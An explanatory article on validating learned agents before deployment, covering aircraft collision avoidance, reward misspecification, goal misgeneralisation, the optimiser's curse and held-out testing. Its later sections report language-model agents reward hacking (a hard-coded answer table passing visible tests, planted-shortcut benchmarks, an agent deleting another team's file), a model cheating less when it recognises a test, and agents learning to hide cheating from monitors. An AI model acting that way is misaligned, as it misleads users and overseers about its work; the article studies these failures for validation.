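# Validating learned decision-making agents before deployment

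## What is checked, and what the words mean

A learned decision-making agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions and whose behaviour comes from optimising a measure of success, not from rules a person wrote. Such an agent can be driving software, a treatment policy that recommends doses day by day, the logic that tells airline pilots to climb or descend away from another aircraft, or a language-model agent that carries out computer tasks by calling software tools. Validation means finding out, before the agent goes into service, whether it behaves as its makers and users intend in the conditions where it will work. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that such autonomous systems can make dangerous activities safer and more efficient, but only after rigorous testing.

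An **agent** repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its **policy** is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, and may be a page of if-then statements, a table of numbers or a large neural network. A **trajectory** is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. The **objective** is the quantity that the makers set the optimiser to maximise, usually a reward added up over the trajectory, or a cost with a minus sign.

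Validation should judge the whole trajectory, because individual actions can look fine even when the run goes wrong. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beyond Component Testing* about language-model agents, whose failures often arise from interactions among the planner, memory, tools and users rather than from any one of them.

### A small collision problem

A toy problem from *Policy Validation*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), illustrates the terms. A companion page, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, gives the full set-up. Another aircraft, the intruder, approaches head-on at a constant closing speed. The state consists of the altitude of the agent's own aircraft relative to the intruder, its vertical rate, the previous advisory, and the time left until closest approach. Every second the agent picks one of three actions: no advisory,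 climb at 5 metres per second, or descend at 5 metres per second. An advisory can change the vertical rate by at most 1 metre per second each second. The model also adds a random change of −2, 0 or +2 metres per second to that rate, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

The optimiser minimises the expected total of two penalties: 1 for a collision, defined as a vertical gap under 50 metres at the moment the aircraft meet, and 0.01 for each change of advisory. One collision therefore adds as much to the total as a hundred changes of advisory, and an extra change lowers the expected total only if it reduces the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point.

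The chapter also gives a policy written by hand rather than found by optimisation: if less than 30 seconds remain and the gap is under 50 metres, climb when above the intruder and descend otherwise. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, 40 seconds apart, and every random kick is zero. The descend advisory comes on with 29 seconds left. The aircraft takes five seconds to reach its full rate of descent, the gap reaches 50 metres with 16 seconds left, and the advisory goes off. The aircraft keeps sinking and passes 130 metres below the intruder. That trajectory has two changes of advisory and no collision, so it scores −0.02.

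How likely is it? The probability of a trajectory τ is the probability of its starting state times the probability of every transition after that:

P(τ) = b(s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here b(s₁) is the probability of starting in state s₁, and T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) is the probability that state s₂ follows when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. The policy chooses the actions, so different policies make different trajectories likely. If the agent draws its actions at random, as language-model agents commonly do, each step adds a factor for the probability of the action drawn. In the example, each of the forty transitions has probability 0.5, so the run has probability 0.5⁴⁰ given the starting state. That is a little under one in a trillion, yet it is the most likely run from that start. The kicks can fall in 3⁴⁰ different sequences, about 10¹⁹, so validators study the distribution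 of trajectories and put little weight on any single one.

Dynamic programming starts at the moment the aircraft meet and works back one second at a time. At each step, it considers every action in every state, averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and stores the action with the best average for each state. The stored actions form an optimal policy for that model, apart from errors caused by the coarseness of the grid used to represent the states.

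The resulting policy has features that nobody specified by hand. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, plot such a policy for a similar three-action problem. When the intruder is almost level and still some way off, the policy gives no advisory, because after a short wait it will be clear whether to climb or descend. It also gives none in the last moments before a collision that neither a climb nor a descent could prevent. Both make sense given the costs, but the costs don't establish whether a pilot would want silence in those last moments.

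### TCAS and ACAS X

The toy is a much reduced version of a real system. Since the mid-1990s airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks imminent, tells the crew to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. The United States requires it on turbine aircraft with more than 30 seats. TCAS follows rules that project both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough. Many other rules and parameters supplement this core logic. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Kochenderfer (2010) described logic that engineers had hand-crafted over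 many years, with some heuristic rules "whose justification has been lost", and proposed computing the logic from probabilistic models and a cost metric instead.

That proposal was part of the work that led to ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. Its logic is a table of numbers computed by dynamic programming. In flight, the system looks up the value of each advisory and picks the best. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, chooses among the same vertical advisories as TCAS. As Katz and colleagues describe it, its state is the toy's state plus the intruder's vertical rate. Like the toy, it has a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

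The toy leaves out some features of ACAS X. Real sensors are noisy, so ACAS X weights the table's values by the probability of each state the aircraft might be in. During flight, it also adds penalties for things that were hard to build into the table, such as descending close to the ground. The table itself doesn't change during flight, so ACAS X is "learned" only in the sense that an optimiser produced its behaviour beforehand.

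ACAS X is a useful case because its optimisation, testing and revision are all publicly documented. Much of the documentation comes from people who built the system, which is a reason for some caution about its favourable findings. Kochenderfer, one of those people, is also a co-author of the review by Katz and colleagues.

### The question for the optimiser and the question for the validator

Optimisation searches for the policy that scores best on the objective in the **planning model**, which is the model or simulator the optimiser uses to work out the policy. Validation then checks whether the resulting policy does what people want in operation.

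Optimisation always produces a policy, even when every candidate is poor, but validation can reject that policy. *Policy Validation* therefore includes not deploying the system among the possible responses to a worrying failure. A policy chosen by optimisation can fail validation because the objective omits some of what people want and the planning model misrepresents parts of the world.

To find fatal flaws before the policy goes into operation, validators do most testing in an **evaluation model**, the model or simulator in which they try out the finished policy. The chapter advises against reusing the planning model for this. It recommends a fairly simple planning model, so that the optimiser does not fit the policy closely to assumptions that may be false, and an evaluation model as complex as the validators can justify. For aircraft, this might mean planning on a coarse grid of altitudes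 and vertical rates, then testing in a continuous, high-fidelity flight simulation.

### Verification, validation and some confusing neighbours

Software engineers had a distinction of this kind long before learned agents. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed it as two questions. The question for verification is "Am I building the product right?", and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?" UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) repeat both.

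Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, distinguish verification from validation. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a specification and the code that implements it, and a good specification leaves no room for dispute about the result. Validation compares a description or a running system with actual needs, which takes human judgement, and people can misunderstand one another or disagree.

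Collision avoidance shows why both verification and validation are necessary. A manufacturer's ACAS X unit passes verification if it returns exactly the advisory that the published logic prescribes in every state. That does not establish that the logic keeps aircraft apart or that crews will follow its advisories. The TCAS logic projects each manoeuvre on the assumption that the pilots will carry it out after a five-second delay. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory, and their aircraft collided with another. According to Katz and colleagues, one factor in the accident was the logic's weakness when behaviour departs from its assumptions. Checking the code against the specification would not have exposed that weakness, because the assumption was part of the specified logic.

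Usage is looser than Boehm's questions suggest. The UC Irvine slides take a formal definition from the same 1984 article, in which validation means ensuring "compliance with software requirements". Many readers would call that verification. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reported that practitioners treated verification and validation as a single activity, "V&V". *Software is infrastructure* (2025) keeps to the older sense, in which validation is an attempt to ensure that the product fulfils its specific intended purpose. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, a systems engineering reference article, Pullum writes that AI does not change the definitions, although it does require new methods.

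People who validate an agent do a lot of verification. They write down parts of the intended behaviour as requirements and check the agent against each one. For this work to count as validation, someone also has to ask whether the requirements captured what people wanted.

Machine learning has its own use of the word "validation", which causes confusion. When building a model, developers usually divide their data, train candidate models on one part, and use another part, the "validation set", to choose among the candidates and adjust their settings. A guide from the publisher Packt defines validation in machine learning as ensuring that a model generalises to data it can expect to meet. This is closer to validating an agent, but it still concerns only the model. Another Packt guide warns that a model is one part of a larger system, and that validating the model leaves the other components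 unchecked. A developer may therefore report good "validation results" for a driving model without having established anything about the car.

Simulation specialists use "validation" to mean checking the simulator. Balci (1998) defines it as substantiating that a model, within its domain of applicability, behaves accurately enough for the study's objectives. People validating an agent depend on this work, because a collision rate from a simulator full of unrealistic encounters is weak evidence about the rate in real airspace. But validating the simulator does not validate the agent, because an agent can perform badly in an accurate simulator.

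### Who validates, and when

The makers test first and most often, while the design is still changing. In aviation, as Katz and colleagues describe it, the design team then reports its safety and alerting results to committees of two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Participants include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and controllers. Outside groups often run their own evaluations. Once the committees agree on a standard, authorities such as the FAA and its European counterpart approve the equipment, its installation and its use. Testing continues after approval. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory to manoeuvre, and analysts collect these messages to look for faults.

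Language-model agents have no comparably settled routine. Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers on validating agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour and only 14 mainly about whether an agent stays valid over time. These counts measure how much researchers have published, not how good the work is. Mirto and colleagues also observe that existing surveys cover how people build agents and how well the agents score, but are not organised around the evidence that would justify trusting an agent in deployment.

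Validation follows roughly the same steps for any agent. Validators write down the intended behaviour, the conditions in which the agent must work, and the result that will count as a pass. They keep the final test away from the people and programs that train and select the agent. They build a test environment and check that it resembles operation. They then use it to estimate how often the agent fails, to look for failures they did not anticipate, and where possible to prove that certain failures cannot happen. If records of past decisions exist, as they do in medicine, validators can use them to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Trials in the real environment follow, and then somebody decides whether to deploy the agent. If the agent fails at any stage, the designers may have to revise the costs, the model or the requirements, as happened repeatedly with ACAS X, and the changed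 agent needs testing again.

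## Why a high score on the objective does not show that an agent is fit to deploy

Optimisation produces a policy and a score that estimates how much reward the policy will earn. A high score would show that the policy is fit to deploy if the objective captured everything people want, the planning model matched the world, the optimiser found the right policy for both, and the score were accurate. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. The four failures have different causes and remedies. In order, they are the objective gap, the model gap, the learning gap and the selection gap.

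### The objective gap

Even the toy collision problem has an objective gap. Under its penalties for collisions and advisory changes, the optimal policy will leave a 0.9% chance of a collision in place if removing it would take one more change of advisory, a trade-off few passengers would accept.

The objective also has no penalty for the time a crew spends under an instruction, or for how far the aircraft strays from its assigned altitude. When the hand-written rule issues a descend advisory and later withdraws it, the run scores −0.02. Leaving the advisory on until the aircraft meet would produce the same flight path but score −0.01, because the advisory changes one fewer time. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) uses the term "utility validation" for checking whether the objective matches the organisation's goals, a check that an agent can fail even if it pursues its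 objective perfectly.

The general pattern goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. A measure that tracks a goal well tends to lose touch with it once people steer by the measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple formula for the case of a reward estimated from human preferences:

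r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

Suppose the optimiser maximises the reward r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is a spurious feature that also raises the reward, and the weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.8, an output with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.76, while an output with q = 0.75 and s = 1 gets 0.80, so the optimiser selects the worse one. How much harm this does depends on how s varies with q. If the two are unrelated, selecting for high reward will usually still raise q, though by less than the reward suggests. If the outputs with the highest s have low q, harder optimisation can lower q even though r predicted q well beforehand.

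Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens as the optimiser gets stronger. Across four simulated environments (highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), they defined the true rewards and nine proxy rewards, each wrong in one of three ways. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative weights. A proxy with an "ontological" error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. A proxy with an error of scope measures only part of what matters, such as traffic on the highways but not on the side streets. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them on the true reward, and varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment.

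Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size. One of the abrupt cases was a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge their cars into the main traffic, which slowed it a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Traffic on the main road then went faster, and since far more cars were there than on the ramp, average speed rose. The average commute got longer, however, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

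Checking beforehand that the proxy tracks the true reward would not reliably have caught this. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of a policy and found it positive in nearly every case, including some where the true reward later dropped. The correlation was negative only in the on-ramp case with average speed.

The count of five in nine does not estimate how often objectives go wrong in practice, because the same people wrote both the proxies and the true rewards. One of the five is also open to dispute. In the insulin environment, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin and treatment cost more overall. Many patients would consider that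 an improvement. The experiment also shows, then, that someone has to decide what the true objective is and that people can disagree about it.

### The model gap

When the planning model overestimates how well an action works, policies that rely on that action score higher than they should, and the optimiser selects them for that reason. Because this selection favours errors that raise the score, the model's errors do not average out.

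The toy's planning model lets an advisory change the vertical rate by up to 1 metre per second each second. From level flight, ignoring the random kicks, the aircraft needs about 13 seconds to open a gap of 50 metres. If the real limit were 0.25, it would need about 20 seconds. A policy optimised for the more agile aircraft can wait in situations where the slower one would have to start at once, and it often benefits from waiting because the advisory may turn out to be unnecessary. *Policy Validation* reports that the policy optimised for a limit of 1 did poorly from some starting states when the limit was 0.25 and was slightly safer than planned when it was 1.25, so whether a model error is dangerous can depend on its direction.

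A mistake in the simulator can have the same effect. In one of their Riverraid set-ups, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, and they kept collecting reward as simulated time passed. The high score would not have aroused suspicion, and running more simulations would not have helped, because every run contained the same bug.

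### The learning gap

For the toy problem, dynamic programming finds the best policy the grid allows. Most learned agents come from methods that improve a neural network in small steps until progress or money runs out, and these methods can stop at a poor solution. Pan and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents playing Atari games settled into a loop that repeatedly gave a small reward.

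The search may also cover too few policies. For example, the hand-written collision rule does not use the aircraft's vertical rate, whatever values its two thresholds take. According to *Policy Validation*, the optimal policy is much safer than this rule and issues advisories about as often. A team that compared only versions of the rule would still find a best one, but its score would not show that a much better policy existed.

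Evaluators can spot a poor solution by comparing it with a good one, but the learning gap is harder to see when an agent performs excellently in training and has learned the wrong rule. In **goal misgeneralisation**, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

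A well-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but at a random reachable spot in the test levels. In the test levels, the trained agents dodged obstacles as competently as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

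The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the training score could not show which one the agent had learned. The agent could also have learned to head for the wall behind the coin, and Langosco and colleagues tested that by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how well things are going during training, gave its highest values at the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

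Two further experiments tested different ambiguities. An agent trained in mazes to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It could not have learned from its training whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

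More varied training helps, but it is hard to predict how much. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. Langosco and colleagues also started with a maze whose goal was always near the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region where the goal could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

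A little variety in training may not be enough. If the coin lies elsewhere in one training level in a thousand, an agent that always misses it there loses 0.01 points from an average of about 10, and training can easily stop before removing so small a loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises the average reward, but not training that approximately minimises the worst expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable result in a given environment. In tests on small grid worlds, the usual method of training on randomly varied environments still produced misgeneralisation. Methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

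All these experiments took place in small game worlds, and the researchers deliberately made the wrong rule fit the training levels. The experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong rule even when the objective is correct, but not how often this happens in deployed agents. In reward misspecification, an agent that exploits a bad objective keeps scoring well on it, so further scoring against that objective will not expose the fault. By contrast, an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a good objective will score badly in a situation where the learned and intended goals diverge, but testers have to think of including that situation.

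### The selection gap

Even if the objective, the model and the optimiser are all sound, the winning policy's score will tend to be too high, because the developers chose the policy for its score. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the **optimiser's curse** in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019) gives the short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

Let each policy i have a true value v(i) and an estimated value e(i). The estimates are unbiased, so that for any policy fixed in advance the error e(i) − v(i) averages zero. Let w be the policy with the highest estimate and b the policy that is truly best. Then

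e(w) − v(w) ≥ e(w) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

Let b be the policy with the highest true value v, and w the selected policy, which has the highest estimated value e. No policy has a true value above v(b) or an estimate above e(w), so e(w) − v(w) is at least e(b) − v(b). Each estimate is unbiased, and which policy is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so e(b) − v(b) averages zero. The average of e(w) − v(w) is therefore zero or more, which means the estimate for the selected policy tends to be too high.

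The size of the effect is easiest to find when n policies are equally good, with a true value of 0 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate falls below some number z only if all n estimates do, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the highest estimate, and its average is

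∫ z × n × Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ × φ(z) dz

where φ is the normal density. For ten policies this comes to 1.54, and for a hundred to 2.51. The winner's true value is 0 in both cases, so the whole amount is illusion.

Suppose a team compares several tunings of a collision avoidance system, each with a true collision probability of 2% in some set of difficult encounters. The team tests each tuning on a separate set of 10,000 simulated encounters, so the standard error of each estimated rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or about 0.14 percentage points. If the team picks the tuning with the lowest estimated rate, that estimate will tend to be below the true 2%.

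| Equally good tunings compared | Average error in the winner's favour, in standard errors | Collision rate the team would report (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.78% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.65% |

If the team tried a hundred tunings, it would report an improvement of about a sixth that does not exist. Dynamic programming on a known model avoids this error because it calculates averages exactly instead of sampling them. The error returns when designers compare finished policies in simulation.

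The winning policy's score overestimates its true value most when the candidates are equally good. When they differ, the best one often wins on merit, with less help from luck. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, so real differences reduce the overestimate less than it suggested. The overestimate is also smaller when the candidates share errors. If every tuning flies through the same encounters, an unusually easy set raises all their scores without giving any of them an advantage.

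Picking the policy with the highest test score tends to inflate the reported score, which is usually a bigger problem than the choice itself. If the candidates are equally good, picking the luckiest does harm only if someone relies on its score. But if the team has tested some candidates less thoroughly than others, their scores are noisier and so more likely to come out on top, and the team may choose a worse policy.

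Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst starts with a prior belief about how good such policies tend to be and pulls each estimate towards it. If true values vary between candidates with variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², the estimate keeps only a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of its distance from the prior average. If the policies are equally good, τ² is zero and the winner's apparent lead correctly disappears. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get these probabilities. For a team that can run more simulations, it is simpler to test the winner again on fresh encounters. The new estimate is unbiased because it played no part in the choice, but it stops being unbiased if the team also uses the fresh results to choose.

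### Language-model agents that satisfy the score and not the task

**Reward hacking** is when an agent earns a high score in a way that its makers or users did not intend. The cars that stopped on the ramp learned to do this in training. Language-model agents also do it during use, when a user gives them a task and a program that scores the result. This second case is mainly an objective gap, with the scoring program as the objective.

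*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming jobs, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. Each job came with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as ordinary use would. Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on jobs under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on jobs over 25,000 lines.

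OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the candidates selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

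Tricks like this were rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This is closer to unfinished work than to cheating, and some of the gap must reflect difficulty, since combinations of features are harder to program than single ones. Either way, the visible score was misleading for a buyer of the software.

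*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents take a shortcut they could avoid. The agents built statistical models on synthetic data and tried to improve their score on a public test set. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on a hidden set. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up their past values instead of making a prediction. Two AI judges classed the solutions from seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as reward hacking in an average of 57.1% of runs. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. Its rate was 46.8% in the runs where it logged any.

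The agents might have taken such shortcuts because the basic instructions asked only for a better score, so Prasad and colleagues added an explicit rule against them in half the runs. The average hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the fall, with its rate dropping from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose. Ignorance explains little of the hacking, since for six of the seven agents, the transcripts of most hacked runs showed some awareness of the problem.

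Developers run similar tests and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, or 20.0% when instructed not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% without that instruction and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

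Some newer models do much better on such tests. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

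A low cheating rate in tests may not carry over to use. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tasks where cheating was tempting, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line added, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, a model that recognises a test will cheat less in it than it does elsewhere.

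High scores can also mislead without any hacking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### Would a better objective and a better simulator be enough?

If a problem is small enough, the agent's makers can fix the faults in the objective and simulator, and the score is then enough to validate the agent. In noughts and crosses, for example, a programmer can write down the exact rules and aim, compute the best move in every position, and calculate its value without sampling. This closes all four gaps, so separate testing would only look for bugs in the program.

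Outside such problems, a better objective does narrow the objective gap, but someone must first find out what is wrong with the current one. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) counts a reward as misspecified when the resulting policy does not meet the user's expectations. The causes it lists include users' mistaken beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to predict what behaviour a reward will produce. If that is right, people will often discover that a reward is wrong by examining the agent's behaviour, as validation does.

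Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the tests that coding agents could see. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests shrank from 35 points to 9 for a database job, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other jobs. The added tests seemed to help where the agent was able to do the work but had lacked the incentive.

A better simulator narrows the model gap, but Dixon points out that better calibration cannot repair a poor choice of states. If a financial model has one state for "inflation shock", it does not distinguish inflation with strong growth from inflation with a shrinking economy, and this error affects every forecast and decision based on the model. A better simulator can even do harm while the objective is still wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with a biased reward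 model and a more accurate model of the world will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The pandemic experiment by Pan and colleagues modestly supports this. When they gave the agent better information by testing the population more often, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

Improving the reward or the simulator does not in itself close the learning gap. In CoinRun, the reward was exactly right and the agent only had to act in the game itself, so neither the reward nor the simulator needed correcting. Training on a wider range of levels helped. A better simulator would help only if developers used it to train the agent on a wider range of situations.

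Detailed simulators may widen the selection gap because they are usually slow. If each run takes a hundred times as long, the same computing budget allows 100 encounters per tuning instead of 10,000, and the standard error grows tenfold. With a true collision rate of 2%, a tuning has about a 13% chance of having no collisions in 100 encounters. Among a hundred equally good tunings, about thirteen would have no collisions, and the team would choose one of those.

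## Keeping the test separate from training and selection

A test keeps far more of its value if developers use its result only to accept or reject an agent, rather than to change the agent until the result improves. The ideal is a **held-out test**, whose cases and results played no part in training or selecting the agent. A new test can be fully held out for the first agent that takes it. It is less held out for agents that developers build after seeing an earlier one fail, and how much less depends on what they learned from the failure.

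### Two uses of the same test

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an AI model. One idea in ten yields an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a tiny change to the parameters of a misaligned model that fails the test would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

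Imagine first that the developer saves the test for the end of training, throws away any model that fails, and starts afresh with another idea picked at random. Of every 100 ideas, 10 yield aligned models, 9 of which pass. The other 90 yield misaligned models, and 9 of those pass too. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1

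Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developer has to train about 5.6 models (1/0.18) on average to get one that passes.

Suppose the developer now adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the penalty, and for a misaligned model the smallest change that does so is one that evades the test and leaves its goals as they were. Nearly every model then passes, aligned or not, so a pass leaves the chance that the model is aligned at about 10%. This figure is a guess about how training would behave, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic.

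Rejecting models that fail the test filters out most of the bad ones without changing how often training produces them. Training on the test teaches bad models to pass while they remain bad, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Experiments with coding agents support this distinction. When developers penalise an agent each time a monitor spots cheating in its written reasoning, the agent can learn to cheat without writing about it.

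Training against a monitor doesn't always have this effect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training three language models against probes, which are small classifiers that detect a trait from a model's internal activity. The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. Given one dishonest and one honest example, the new probes ranked the pair correctly 98–99% of the time. The figure for harmfulness was 85–90%, and both were close to the results for the original models. Because these results come from new probes, they don't justify using the old probes, which the models had trained against, as an acceptance test.

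### Changing the assumptions

The 50% depends on fairly generous assumptions. If only one idea in a hundred works, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass moves the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. Passing seven tests of that strength would multiply the odds by 128 and raise the probability to 56%, if the tests' mistakes were independent. Extra tests also reject more models. In the original example, passing a second independent test as good as the first would raise the 50% to 90%, but the developer would have to train 11 models on average instead of 5.6.

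The example also treats each idea as a separate draw, so that one failure reveals nothing about the next idea. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the argument, calls this very unrealistic, because the ideas come from people who talk to one another and the models learn from much the same data. Take the extreme case, with a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does, while the test's errors remain independent from one model to the next. A pass at the first attempt still gives 50%. A failure followed by a pass gives

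(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.090 = 10%

The failure and the pass cancel out, and the developer is back at the starting probability. Further failures push it lower.

| Failed models before the first pass | Chance the passing model is aligned, if ideas succeed or fail separately | Chance if all ideas work or none does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
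| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.14% |

A developer who can retry without limit will always get a pass eventually. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. The model that finally passes is then aligned 10% of the time, the same as with no test, but someone who saw only that model and its result would put the chance at 50%. Developers therefore need to record every failed attempt and report it along with the pass.

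Another objection is that real developers don't pick ideas blindly. They study the results, drop methods that failed, adjust methods that nearly passed, and often aim for the highest score they can get instead of stopping at the pass mark. They are optimising on the test, but much more crudely than training does. Training can find the precise change to the parameters that evades the test. A developer who responds to a failure by changing the training data probably won't find that change, so the test keeps some of its value. The true figure for such a developer would then lie somewhere between the 10% and the 50%, but the example doesn't determine where.

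*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends that a developer with a good test and several attempts use the test results to learn which ideas are bad. The post argues that this is always better than choosing at random. A developer can follow this advice and still hold a test back, by using one test to guide development and another to decide whether to accept the agent.

The post also rejects the rule that developers should never train on a test. Training on it may weaken the test but raise the share of aligned models, and the formula multiplies the two effects. Suppose that training on the test cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3. If the share of aligned models rises from 10% to 25%, a model that passes still has a 50% chance of being aligned, and a larger rise makes the chance higher. If the ratio falls to 1, the test is useless, and training on it is the better choice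 only if the share rises above 50%.

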